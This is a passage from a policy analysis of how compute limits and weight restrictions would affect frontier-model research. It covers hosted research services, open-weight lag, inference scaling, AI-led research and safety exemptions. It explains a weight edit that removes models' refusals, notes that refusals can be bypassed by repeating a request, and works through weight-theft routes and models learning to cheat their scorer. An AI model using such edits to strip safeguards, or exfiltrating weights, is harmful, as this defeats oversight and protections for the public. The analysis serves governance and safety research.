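10^7 tokens × 100 layers × 10^4 numbers = 10^13 numbers,

or 20 terabytes at two bytes each, which is 20 times the size of the checkpoint's own file. A host that let customers download that much could easily miss a copy of the weights among the recordings. The safer arrangement is for the host to train the classifiers itself and send back only those. They amount to a million numbers, or two megabytes.

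### Services that already run outside experiments

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, offers remote reading for free. Its software works with PyTorch, the programming library that most AI researchers use. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers write an experiment as if the model were on a laptop. The software turns the instructions into a graph of steps and sends it to NDIF's servers, which already have the model loaded and share it among many users. Researchers therefore don't need to run their own copy, which for a large model would take a dozen or more expensive chips.

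In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed four models: Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and an image generator. Researchers could also have other models loaded on demand. Training Llama-3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the reference checkpoint's total. A student with a laptop can therefore probe or ablate a model with more inherited compute than any worked example here, though it dates from 2024 and newer models have long surpassed it.

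Every model on that list is open-weight, so NDIF doesn't need to keep the weights secret. The project page for *NNsight and NDIF* lists model parameters, internal activity and gradients among the things users can read. Gradients are the results of the backward calculation, and a user could in principle train an adapter from them. The host of a closed model would have to remove access to the parameters and would probably limit how much users could read of the activity and gradients.

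Tinker, a commercial service from Thinking Machines Lab, can run the experiments that change weights. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the customer's program calls four functions, which generate text, compute gradients, update the weights and save the result. The data and the training program stay on the customer's side. Because the customer can generate attempts, score them with any program and then request an update, Tinker supports test experiment 2 as well as 1 and 5. By October 2026 its models ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters and included versions of Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, gpt-oss and the company's own Inkling. According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a profile for investors, Tinker trains LoRA adapters rather than full weights, and customers can download what they have trained.

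In November, Thinking Machines Lab briefly ran Tinker under conditions similar to the rule discussed here. Customers could fine-tune and query their own versions of a new 594-billion-parameter model but could not download the weights. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says the company planned to keep the weights closed for about a week, while outside testers finished their safety checks, and then publish them. The episode shows that hosted fine-tuning of a closed model is technically routine.

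Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have a different kind of access: they test leading closed models under arrangements with the developers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That is at most 875 million tokens per model, which would take 1.75 × 10^20 FLOP on the reference checkpoint. In a longer test, models attacked a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens for each of ten runs.

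Tests like these need only text access, because the model acts by writing commands. But AISI also mentions safety research that requires the weights, including some work by its own Model Transparency team. If a government institute needs weights for some of its work, independent academics probably do too.

### What a host can limit

The ablations in test experiment 3 take 10^20 FLOP, and the fine-tuning in test experiment 1 takes 3 × 10^19. Any limit on researchers' own compute that permits the ablations must therefore permit the fine-tuning too, although only the fine-tuning produces a more capable model. A host could allow unlimited ablation and refuse all training, because reading a layer and updating a weight are different requests to its servers.

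The host could also set separate quotas for training and for reading internal activity. Suppose each project may train on 100 million tokens and read internal activity without limit. A project could then run test experiment 1 twice, but it would have to stop test experiment 2 after a sixteenth of its 1.6 billion tokens. Test experiments 3 and 4 would be unaffected. Splitting the work into many small runs would not get around the quota, because the host counts each project's total use.

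Hosting also makes it much easier for inspectors to establish where a model came from. The host loaded the model, so it knows which checkpoint the experiment starts from, and it can keep each fine-tuned version linked to its parent.

The host can see only part of an experiment. Tinker's servers receive the tokens and carry out the updates, but the program that scores the attempts and the reason for running the experiment remain with the customer. An official would have to ask for the code to tell ordinary fine-tuning from a test of a new fine-tuning method. Thinking Machines Lab also promises that customers own their content, and the audit log it advertises is for the customer's administrators, so a regulator would need the company to change those terms. Someone could also spread an experiment over several accounts or hosts, so quotas would require identity checks and some sharing of records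 between competitors.

Officials could work on these problems, but a quota enforced at one host is of little use if the customer can download an equally good model and train it at home.

### Weights that are already public

Once a developer publishes weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban a user, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the only common safeguard built into the weights, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo it easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks in AISI's tests, but repeating the request was enough to get past the refusals.

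Companies kept releasing strong models in late 2026. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and its weights became public on 4 November. Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model so far, on 1 December. Thinking Machines Lab tested models on 69 chip-programming problems. Large 4 solved about 50 on average, Kimi K3.1 Pro about 60, and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra 63.

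The reference checkpoint itself now has a close public equivalent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. By the standard formula its pretraining took

6 × 4.1 × 10^10 × 4.5 × 10^13 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

against 1.2 × 10^25 for the reference checkpoint. Anyone with enough memory can run test experiments 1 to 5 on it today without asking permission.

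The lag of open-weight models behind the closed frontier depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of many tests. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026.

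The gap is longer for hacking ability. In AISI's comparison, the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A later estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, one of the models AISI had tested, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

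Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions, possibly because developers train on material resembling the public ones. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that open models are 3 to 7 months behind the closed models on sale and somewhat further behind unreleased ones, since laboratories may reach a score in private well before anyone outside can measure it.

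A restriction adopted now could still cover the weights of the leading closed models, their unreleased versions, and all models trained later, but it could not cover the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Large 4, Ergo or Inkling. MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep running existing models on the grounds, Barnett explains, that they are not catastrophically dangerous.

The public models would also keep improving. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out in the summer. The new version was 64 days behind at release, so post-training alone narrowed the gap by about a month even as the frontier advanced. The Chinese company Z.ai said that its GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

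If a halt froze the closed frontier and people kept improving the public models through post-training at Ivanov's estimated rate of 6.9 points a year, the 8-point gap would close in roughly fourteen months. It would probably take somewhat longer, because the public models could no longer learn from ever stronger closed ones.

Limiting memory is one remaining way for governments to restrict use of the largest released models. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 3 terabytes at 8 bits per weight and 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits. Both exceed the 1,280 gigabytes that MIRI's draft would allow outside declared facilities. A researcher could get under the limit by compressing the model to 3 bits per weight, with some loss of quality, or by using Inkling instead, which fits at 8 bits.

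### The American export control of January 2025

The United States has tried once to control weights by law. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule mostly about chip exports. It also required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing it, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The control on weights was never enforced, so there is no evidence about its results.

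The threshold was high enough to exclude the reference checkpoint, which has an eighth of the compute needed to reach it. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and would also have been excluded, while xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, would have needed a licence. Grok 4 scores 147 on Epoch AI's index. Six months after Grok 4, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 and took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 86 times less. The control would therefore have restricted Grok 4's weights even though the equally capable Kimi K2.5 was free to download.

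The rule exempted published weights. Officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, and no open model had then reached the threshold. American export law already generally excludes published information. Under the exemption, a company might have needed a licence to share a large model privately with one foreign laboratory, but it could have published the same weights worldwide without one. The Commerce Department also planned to stop controlling closed models once a published model had overtaken them. If it had judged this by test scores, and open models had stayed three to seven months behind, each closed model would have become exempt within months of its release.

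Models trained further from published weights posed a harder problem, because a private version of a public model is not public. The rule appears to have left such models uncontrolled as long as the further training used little compute relative to the original training. The exact proportion hardly matters for the test experiments, which add far too little compute for the resulting models to be controlled under a rule of this type.

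An export control also restricts where the weights can be sent rather than how people use them. A researcher in California could have run any experiment on a controlled model that the developer allowed, and a researcher abroad could still have queried the model through a hosted service, which returns answers without exporting the weights.

The larger weakness is that the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from China, where an American licence requirement does not apply. For an international version, Scher points to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods and added hacking software to their list in 2013. China is not a member, and a restriction on weights that did not include China would not have made Kimi K3.1 Pro any less available.

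### Whether controlling weights controls the inherited compute

The argument for restricting weights can be set out in four steps:

1. An experiment inherits a checkpoint's compute only by using its weights, either directly or through whoever holds them.
2. Anyone refused access would have to repeat the pretraining, which for the reference checkpoint takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and thousands of chips.
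3. Governments can find and stop computations that need thousands of chips.
4. So whoever controls the weights controls the use of the inherited compute.

The attraction is that nobody has to count anything. A checkpoint trained with 10^25 FLOP and one trained with 10^26 need the same lock.

Distillation is an exception to the first step, because training another model on a model's answers can transfer some of its ability without access to the weights. A host can limit this by capping how much text a customer receives, but ordinary customers also want a lot of text. The second step weakens as training methods improve, so a limit on weights would also need a limit on pretraining research. It also assumes that the researcher needs this particular checkpoint. For most experiments any model of similar ability will do, and Inkling is a free substitute for the reference checkpoint. The argument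 holds only while the restricted model is well ahead of every public one.

Critics' first objection is that restricting access to weights would concentrate research. If only a few companies hold frontier weights, and outsiders need their permission to study the models, those companies decide what research outsiders can do on their products. Some of the outsiders asking for permission would also be their competitors. A rule that binds only outsiders would make this worse, since the companies' own staff could keep experimenting without limit.

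Supporters can reply that researchers already depend on the companies for access to closed models, and that the rule could apply to everyone. A company's own researchers would then have to run their experiments through the same logged interface as outsiders, under the same quotas, while a separate team held the weights. Alternatively, a public host like NDIF could hold copies of closed models and decide on applications itself. That would spread research more widely, but companies would resist handing over their most valuable files, and each additional host would be another place they could be stolen from.

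Some defenders of open weights think restricting them would harm more than research. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. They may both be right, since Delangue's example concerns a model that is already public, which a new restriction would not take away, while Papadatos is mainly concerned about future models.

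An outside auditor who studies a model through the developer's servers also has to trust that the servers ran the right model and returned its true internal activity. With a downloaded copy, a second laboratory can repeat the work and catch a mistake or fraud. Companies that host models also change and retire them, whereas AISI describes published weights as a base that "providers can't change or deprecate". If a company replaced a model halfway through a study, the researchers might be unable to finish it, and others might be unable to repeat it.

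Most of this can be solved technically. A host could keep old checkpoints available for a fixed number of years and publish a fingerprint of each. An inspector with access to the weights could then rerun a random sample of the experiments and compare the results. But this check provides little assurance unless someone outside the company holds the weights or can enter the building where they are kept. A restriction that preserves outside checking would therefore have to let at least a few trusted parties besides the developer hold the weights, whether or not it also exempts safety work.

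Theft is the most serious objection, because a successful theft can't be undone. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second can send the one-terabyte reference checkpoint in a little over two hours. Barnett points out that training already spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many more along the way, so there are many places to steal them from. Under an international agreement, the developer or its government might also want to keep a hidden copy, and could extract one far more easily than an outsider could.

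A dedicated research host could make theft of the weights much slower by limiting all outgoing data. At one gigabyte a day, a terabyte of weights would take nearly three years to copy out. Under the same limit, the classifiers from test experiment 4 could be sent out almost at once, and the teacher's billion tokens in test experiment 5, at about four bytes each, would take four days. A commercial service can't use such a tight limit because its normal traffic is far larger. A terabyte is equivalent to only about 250 billion tokens of text, so a thief could hide the weights among the service's answers. A network limit also doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive.

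Scher lists tighter company security among the ways to keep dangerous models from spreading, but concedes that it is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. How much that matters depends on whom the restriction is meant to stop. A state that steals a frontier model has every reason to keep it secret, so most universities, start-ups and criminals would remain without it, and the restriction would still be largely effective domestically. It would be far less effective between rival governments, because each would have to assume that the other might already have the weights. Barnett thinks that if weights have leaked to only a few people, authorities might stop them from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to confirm that they had.

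## Experiments that change no weights, and safety research

A host that lets researchers inspect a model but not train it has to decide which experiments count as training, as does anyone who sets a research compute ceiling that applies only to training. Several common techniques fall between fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights, and prompting, which changes only the text a model receives. A model can also become more capable without changes to its weights.

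### Where training begins

MIRI's draft agreement defines training as optimising parameters, using gradients or another search or learning method. Scher and colleagues also do not count prompting, or anything else that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, as a method of creating frontier models. Ablation is outside both definitions, but probing, steering and direct editing are harder to classify.

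A probing experiment does train the classifier's own parameters, but the training run is tiny. The difficulty arises if someone uses the classifier to improve the frontier model's results. A classifier that recognises correct solutions can pick the best of many that the model writes, and the two together may solve more problems than the model alone.

Steering adds a list of numbers, or vector, to a model's internal activity as it runs. To find the vector, researchers typically run the model on two sets of texts, for instance honest and dishonest answers, and subtract the average activity on one set from the average on the other. In the simplest case a layer computes Wx + b, where x is its input, W its table of weights and b a fixed vector called the bias. Adding v to the output gives

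(Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v).

Steering therefore has exactly the same effect as changing the bias, which the draft lists as a parameter. Whether it counts as training seems to depend on how the researcher obtains the steering vector v. A researcher can compute v by subtracting two averages, which involves no optimisation, or find it by gradient descent, which is fine-tuning on a very small scale.

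A researcher can also edit weights directly, with no training at all. Suppose r is a vector of length one that marks the direction in a layer's output associated with some behaviour. Replacing W with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

stops the layer from writing anything in that direction. Arditi and colleagues used such an edit in 2024 to make open-weight models stop refusing harmful requests. It takes about 4 FLOP per weight, so editing every weight of the reference checkpoint would take 4 × 10^12 FLOP, as much as processing 20 tokens. Read literally, the draft does not treat this as a training run, because the new weights come from a single calculation, yet the result is a permanently changed model.

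The classification makes no difference under MIRI's FLOP limits, since all three techniques use far less than 10^22 FLOP, but it matters under rules that don't exempt small runs. A chip that checks a model's fingerprint would block the edited file but run the original with a vector added, even if the two behaved identically. A host could better classify these changes by whether the user can keep and use the altered model. It could let a researcher steer or edit a model for a fixed set of test questions and then discard the change, while treating an altered model that serves customers as a modified one.

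The draft is also unclear about whether it restricts research on how to run models. Its article on restricted research covers improvements to training methods, but the accompanying notes call for a ban that also includes inference (running a finished model). Finding a much better way to organise a model's reasoning would fall under the ban in the notes but not under the article's wording on training.

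### More computation for each answer

A model with fixed weights can give better answers if it reasons for longer, makes several attempts or checks its own work. The simplest case is a task with an automatic checker. A model that solves a problem with probability p will succeed at least once in k independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

On the graph-colouring task in *The Invisible Leash?*, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 per cent. If all the problems had been equally hard for the base model, 25 attempts at each would also have brought it to 96 per cent. (Some were harder and needed many more.)

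On the reference checkpoint, 24 extra attempts of 10,000 tokens take 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP per problem. Test experiment 2, the reinforcement learning run, takes a one-time 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. If it improved results as much as the extra attempts, it would save compute only after about 27,000 problems. Someone with a few valuable problems could use extra attempts instead of training, and a ceiling on training would not apply to them.

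Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, examines what this does to thresholds on training compute. Ord cites estimates that ten times as much compute per answer often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining would, and suggests a rule of thumb equivalent to

effective compute = pretraining compute × (increase in compute per answer)^0.7.

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much compute per answer and performs like a model trained with 10^27. The rule of thumb puts the equivalent training compute at 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the estimates behind it give a range of 10^26 to 10^28. Even the lowest figure is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although the model's actual training compute was a tenth of the threshold. For a single question, going from 1,000 to 10 million tokens on the reference checkpoint takes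 only 2 × 10^18 FLOP, the same as test experiment 4.

Ord points out that extra compute helps most on tasks with checkable answers or many steps, and that many techniques reach a plateau after which more compute doesn't help. But that plateau now comes at larger amounts of compute than it used to. OpenAI showed that its reasoning model o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

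Legislators could add the compute used for answers to the total, but Ord sees a serious problem. Existing thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, while a total that included answers would depend on what each user did with the model. Ord tentatively suggests adding a second, lower threshold instead. The rules would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and also any model above, say, 10^24 FLOP whose post-training had prepared it to benefit from a lot of compute per answer. Ord concedes that this would be more complex and less clear-cut.

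By late 2026, the lower threshold would be the one that applies in most cases, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, because leading developers routinely train models to reason at length. The proposal would also be one of the few rules under which a very small experiment could change a model's legal status. Before any training in reasoning, the reference checkpoint lies between the two thresholds, so the rules do not cover it. Test experiment 1 could bring it under the rules by using 3 × 10^19 FLOP to teach it to reason at length, much as 1,000 examples did for s1. Officials would still need a test for when a model is "prepared", and a base model trained on many AI-written solutions from the web may be partly prepared before any post-training.

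Ord wrote when newspapers were reporting that pretraining had stalled at about the scale of GPT-4. That was fairly accurate for OpenAI's base models until late 2025, but training compute across the frontier kept growing, so developers were using more compute per answer as well as larger training runs.

Models can now use far more compute on one task. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. Claude Opus 3 managed about four minutes in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, or 240 times as long. Better training explains part of that increase, but nobody has published a clear estimate of how much comes from training and how much from using more compute per task. AISI allowed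 up to 100 million tokens per run in its simulated network attacks. Processing that many tokens with the reference checkpoint would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP, two-thirds as much as test experiment 1.

Developers can also put the gains from extra computation back into the weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. The program played much better when its network guided a search through thousands of possible continuations than when the network played alone. DeepMind had it play 25,000 games against itself with search, trained the network to predict the search's results, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days the program was rated 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Ord warns that the same cycle might stall quickly in language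 models.

A ceiling that counted only weight updates would miss most of the computation in such a cycle. Suppose the reference checkpoint generates 1,000 attempts at each of the 1,000 problems in test experiment 1, and the researcher then trains it on the best attempt at each problem. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP and training takes 3 × 10^19 FLOP, so generation accounts for more than 98 per cent of the compute.

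### The frontier model as researcher

In the first five test experiments, the frontier model is the object of study or supplies the training text. It can also act as the researcher, choosing a question, writing the code and running the experiment on a much smaller model. If the reference checkpoint processes 10 million tokens to design and supervise test experiment 6, that adds 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 0.02 per cent, to the experiment's own compute. The small model contains no frontier weights, but the checkpoint that designs the experiment took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

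Such work is already common at Anthropic, which published figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report from September 2026, gives the main results. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from 1 per cent in March, and worked with people on more than 90 per cent. It was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured. About 30,000 agents (copies of a model working on tasks) were active on the main internal platform at any one time.

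These are the company's own measurements, but an outside group, METR, has examined their effect using internal data and interviews with staff in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

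*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. There is therefore better evidence that AI does much of the work than there is for how much it speeds the work up.

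Engineering accounts for part of this share, but models are also getting better at choosing what to try. The Next Web reports that, at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

A limit on the compute an experiment itself uses barely affects a model that does research, because designing an experiment takes so few tokens. Such a limit may even favor research by models, since thousands of agents can run thousands of small experiments, each below the limit. A cumulative count would cover this research only if it included models that helped design an experiment, as well as those whose weights or text went into it. The European Commission's guidelines exempt lessons learnt by humans but do not provide for lessons learnt by another model, so they don't settle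 whether models that helped with the design should count.

Rules on which models may run do cover this case. The draft treaty on a global compute cap would forbid all use of the reference checkpoint, including as a researcher. A rule that governs only which models people may experiment on would not cover it, because the experiment in this example is on a small model. Restricting access to weights would cover it only if the host checks what customers use the model for.

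MIRI's draft allows existing models to keep running. When Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence substantially just by running. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI is now much closer to automating its own development. If it reaches that point, the draft's reasoning would require controls on inference too. Such controls would be hard to enforce because, in Scher and colleagues' view, checking that a running model isn't doing forbidden research is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

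The AI Futures Project proposes a rule for this case. A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a new model before the company used it to build the next one. The rule would slow progress more as models became more capable, and would have little effect if AI contributed little to research. But auditors would have to judge whether a model's activity counts as AI research, and the rule would have to apply to outside groups too. Open-weight models are less than nine months behind the closed models on sale, so an outside group could otherwise do its research with a better model than the company was allowed to use.

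### One set of operations for safety and capability

Safety researchers study whether a model will behave dangerously and how to prevent it. They use the same checkpoints and operations as people trying to make a model more capable, so a limit on FLOP affects both groups equally. Each of the test experiments could serve either purpose.

| Test experiment | A possible safety purpose | A possible capability purpose |
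|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuning | see whether training on insecure code causes wider misalignment | raise mathematics scores |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | see whether the model learns to cheat its scorer | train a better programmer |
| 3. Ablation | find the parts that produce refusals | find parts to prune |
| 4. Probing | detect false statements | choose the best of many answers |
| 5. Distillation | see whether a teacher's faults pass to the student | make a strong small model |
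| 6. Pretraining a small model | test the removal of dangerous material from the data | test a more efficient design |

Some safety questions can only be studied with a large model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code study (2026), misalignment appeared consistently only in GPT-4o and the two largest open models, so a researcher limited to small models might have concluded that the effect was rare or had disappeared. The experiment also required changing the models' weights.

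Findings can also pass from safety research to capability research. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. This was interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works inside. Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used a task based on induction heads to diagnose why state-space models, a rival network design, lagged behind transformers. They built a layer that could do the task, and a small hybrid model containing it predicted text slightly better than a transformer.

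Even inside a company, safety and capability research are hard to separate. KSL reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research compute for safety work. Of the compute for research carried out by AI, 12 per cent went to safety. The company calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability research when it served both purposes equally.

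A rule against using AI models as researchers would also slow safety research. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97 per cent. Two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 per cent. The problem had a measurable score, so the result is weaker evidence about safety questions that have no good measure.

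The case for exempting safety research is that the time gained by a slowdown is more useful if that research continues. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quantifies the benefit in an economic model of a single AI company. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51 per cent. These figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed allocation in advance has little downside unless safety work also advances capability. An exemption therefore has to account for safety work that does so, and it could be defined in at least four ways.

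### Exempting research by its purpose

The most direct exemption covers any experiment aimed at safety. MIRI's draft has a limited version, which lets its technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, even for training runs above the general limit. Anyone could repeat the insecure-code study on the reference checkpoint under such an exemption.

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could apply this test. The company knows far more about its research than the regulator does, and most projects will probably mix safety and capability. A company could describe almost any improvement in a model's reliability as safety work.

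Regulators could copy Anthropic's accounting, treat work that serves both safety and capabilities as capability work, and exempt only projects with a clear safety purpose, such as testing whether a model deceives its users. Companies would find it harder to pass off capability work as safety research under this narrower exemption. But it would also exclude some of the most useful research, since a method that makes a model follow its instructions more faithfully usually also makes it a better product.

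### Exempting research by its method

A rule could instead exempt all prompting, probing, ablation and evaluation, and restrict any training of a frontier checkpoint. A host can apply this rule without asking what an experiment is for.

An exemption for experiments that change no weights would exclude the insecure-code study, which requires fine-tuning, but would permit capability research that leaves the weights unchanged. A company could run unlimited ablations to find which parts of its model to prune, or use unlimited prompting to develop better ways of reasoning.

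A small training quota would meet the first objection. At 1,000 tokens per example, the insecure-code study would fit within a quota of 10 million tokens. The host could delete each trained version when the study ended, to keep the quota from producing useful models. The second objection is harder to answer, but some of the gains from studying a model's internals appear only when someone trains a new model. Work on induction heads improved performance only after researchers built and trained a different network, and a limit on pretraining research could prevent that training.

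### Exempting research that its authors publish

The AI Futures Project's plan for minimum shares of compute relies on publication, so that a company gains little by using its safety share for capability research. The group still expects safety work to spill over into capability. In its worked example, 5 per cent of compute goes to capability, and it assumes that the safety work advances capability as much as another 5 per cent would, so the effective capability share is twice the official one.

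Publishing an experiment removes the company's private advantage but spreads the knowledge. That may be acceptable when the aim is to slow a race between companies, but it works against a halt, which is meant to keep better training methods from spreading. Publication could also make the safety work less relevant, because companies would keep their production code out of any experiment they had to publish.

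The AI Futures Project would begin with a safety share of about 5 per cent, which is low enough to tolerate even if companies spent all of it on capability. It would raise the share only if the results were good. It would also let companies withhold some details, such as a model's design, and auditors would decide requests to withhold more. Under a halt, researchers could disclose their work to officials instead of the public. The MIRI draft requires this for its controlled class of research, and it asks each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. A safety team that accidentally found a more efficient training method could report it this way.

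### Exempting research that has prior approval

Officials could also require permission before each experiment. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests a form of this for large training runs. An international project would have a monopoly on runs that exceed a FLOP threshold and aim to build AI that could automate AI research or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. In one version, companies would need permission for every run above the threshold, and trusted companies that accepted oversight could get it. Small experiments on existing checkpoints would all fall below the threshold, so a research ceiling would have to extend the permission requirement to them.

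The number of experiments would then be the main obstacle. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents proposed one experiment a day, officials would receive 30,000 applications a day from that company alone. Safety researchers may also need to act quickly, for instance when a released model starts behaving unexpectedly. Officials would also have to decide before anyone knew the result, which is hard to predict. Few people in 2022 would have expected a study of how transformers copy text to help with the design of a rival architecture.

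Officials could approve research programmes or laboratories instead of single experiments, set a quota for each, and inspect a random sample of the logs afterwards. An approved laboratory could then run the insecure-code study the same day. This works best for research on hosted models, where the logs are complete and the host can suspend a laboratory's access. For a checkpoint that anyone can download, officials would depend on researchers choosing to apply.
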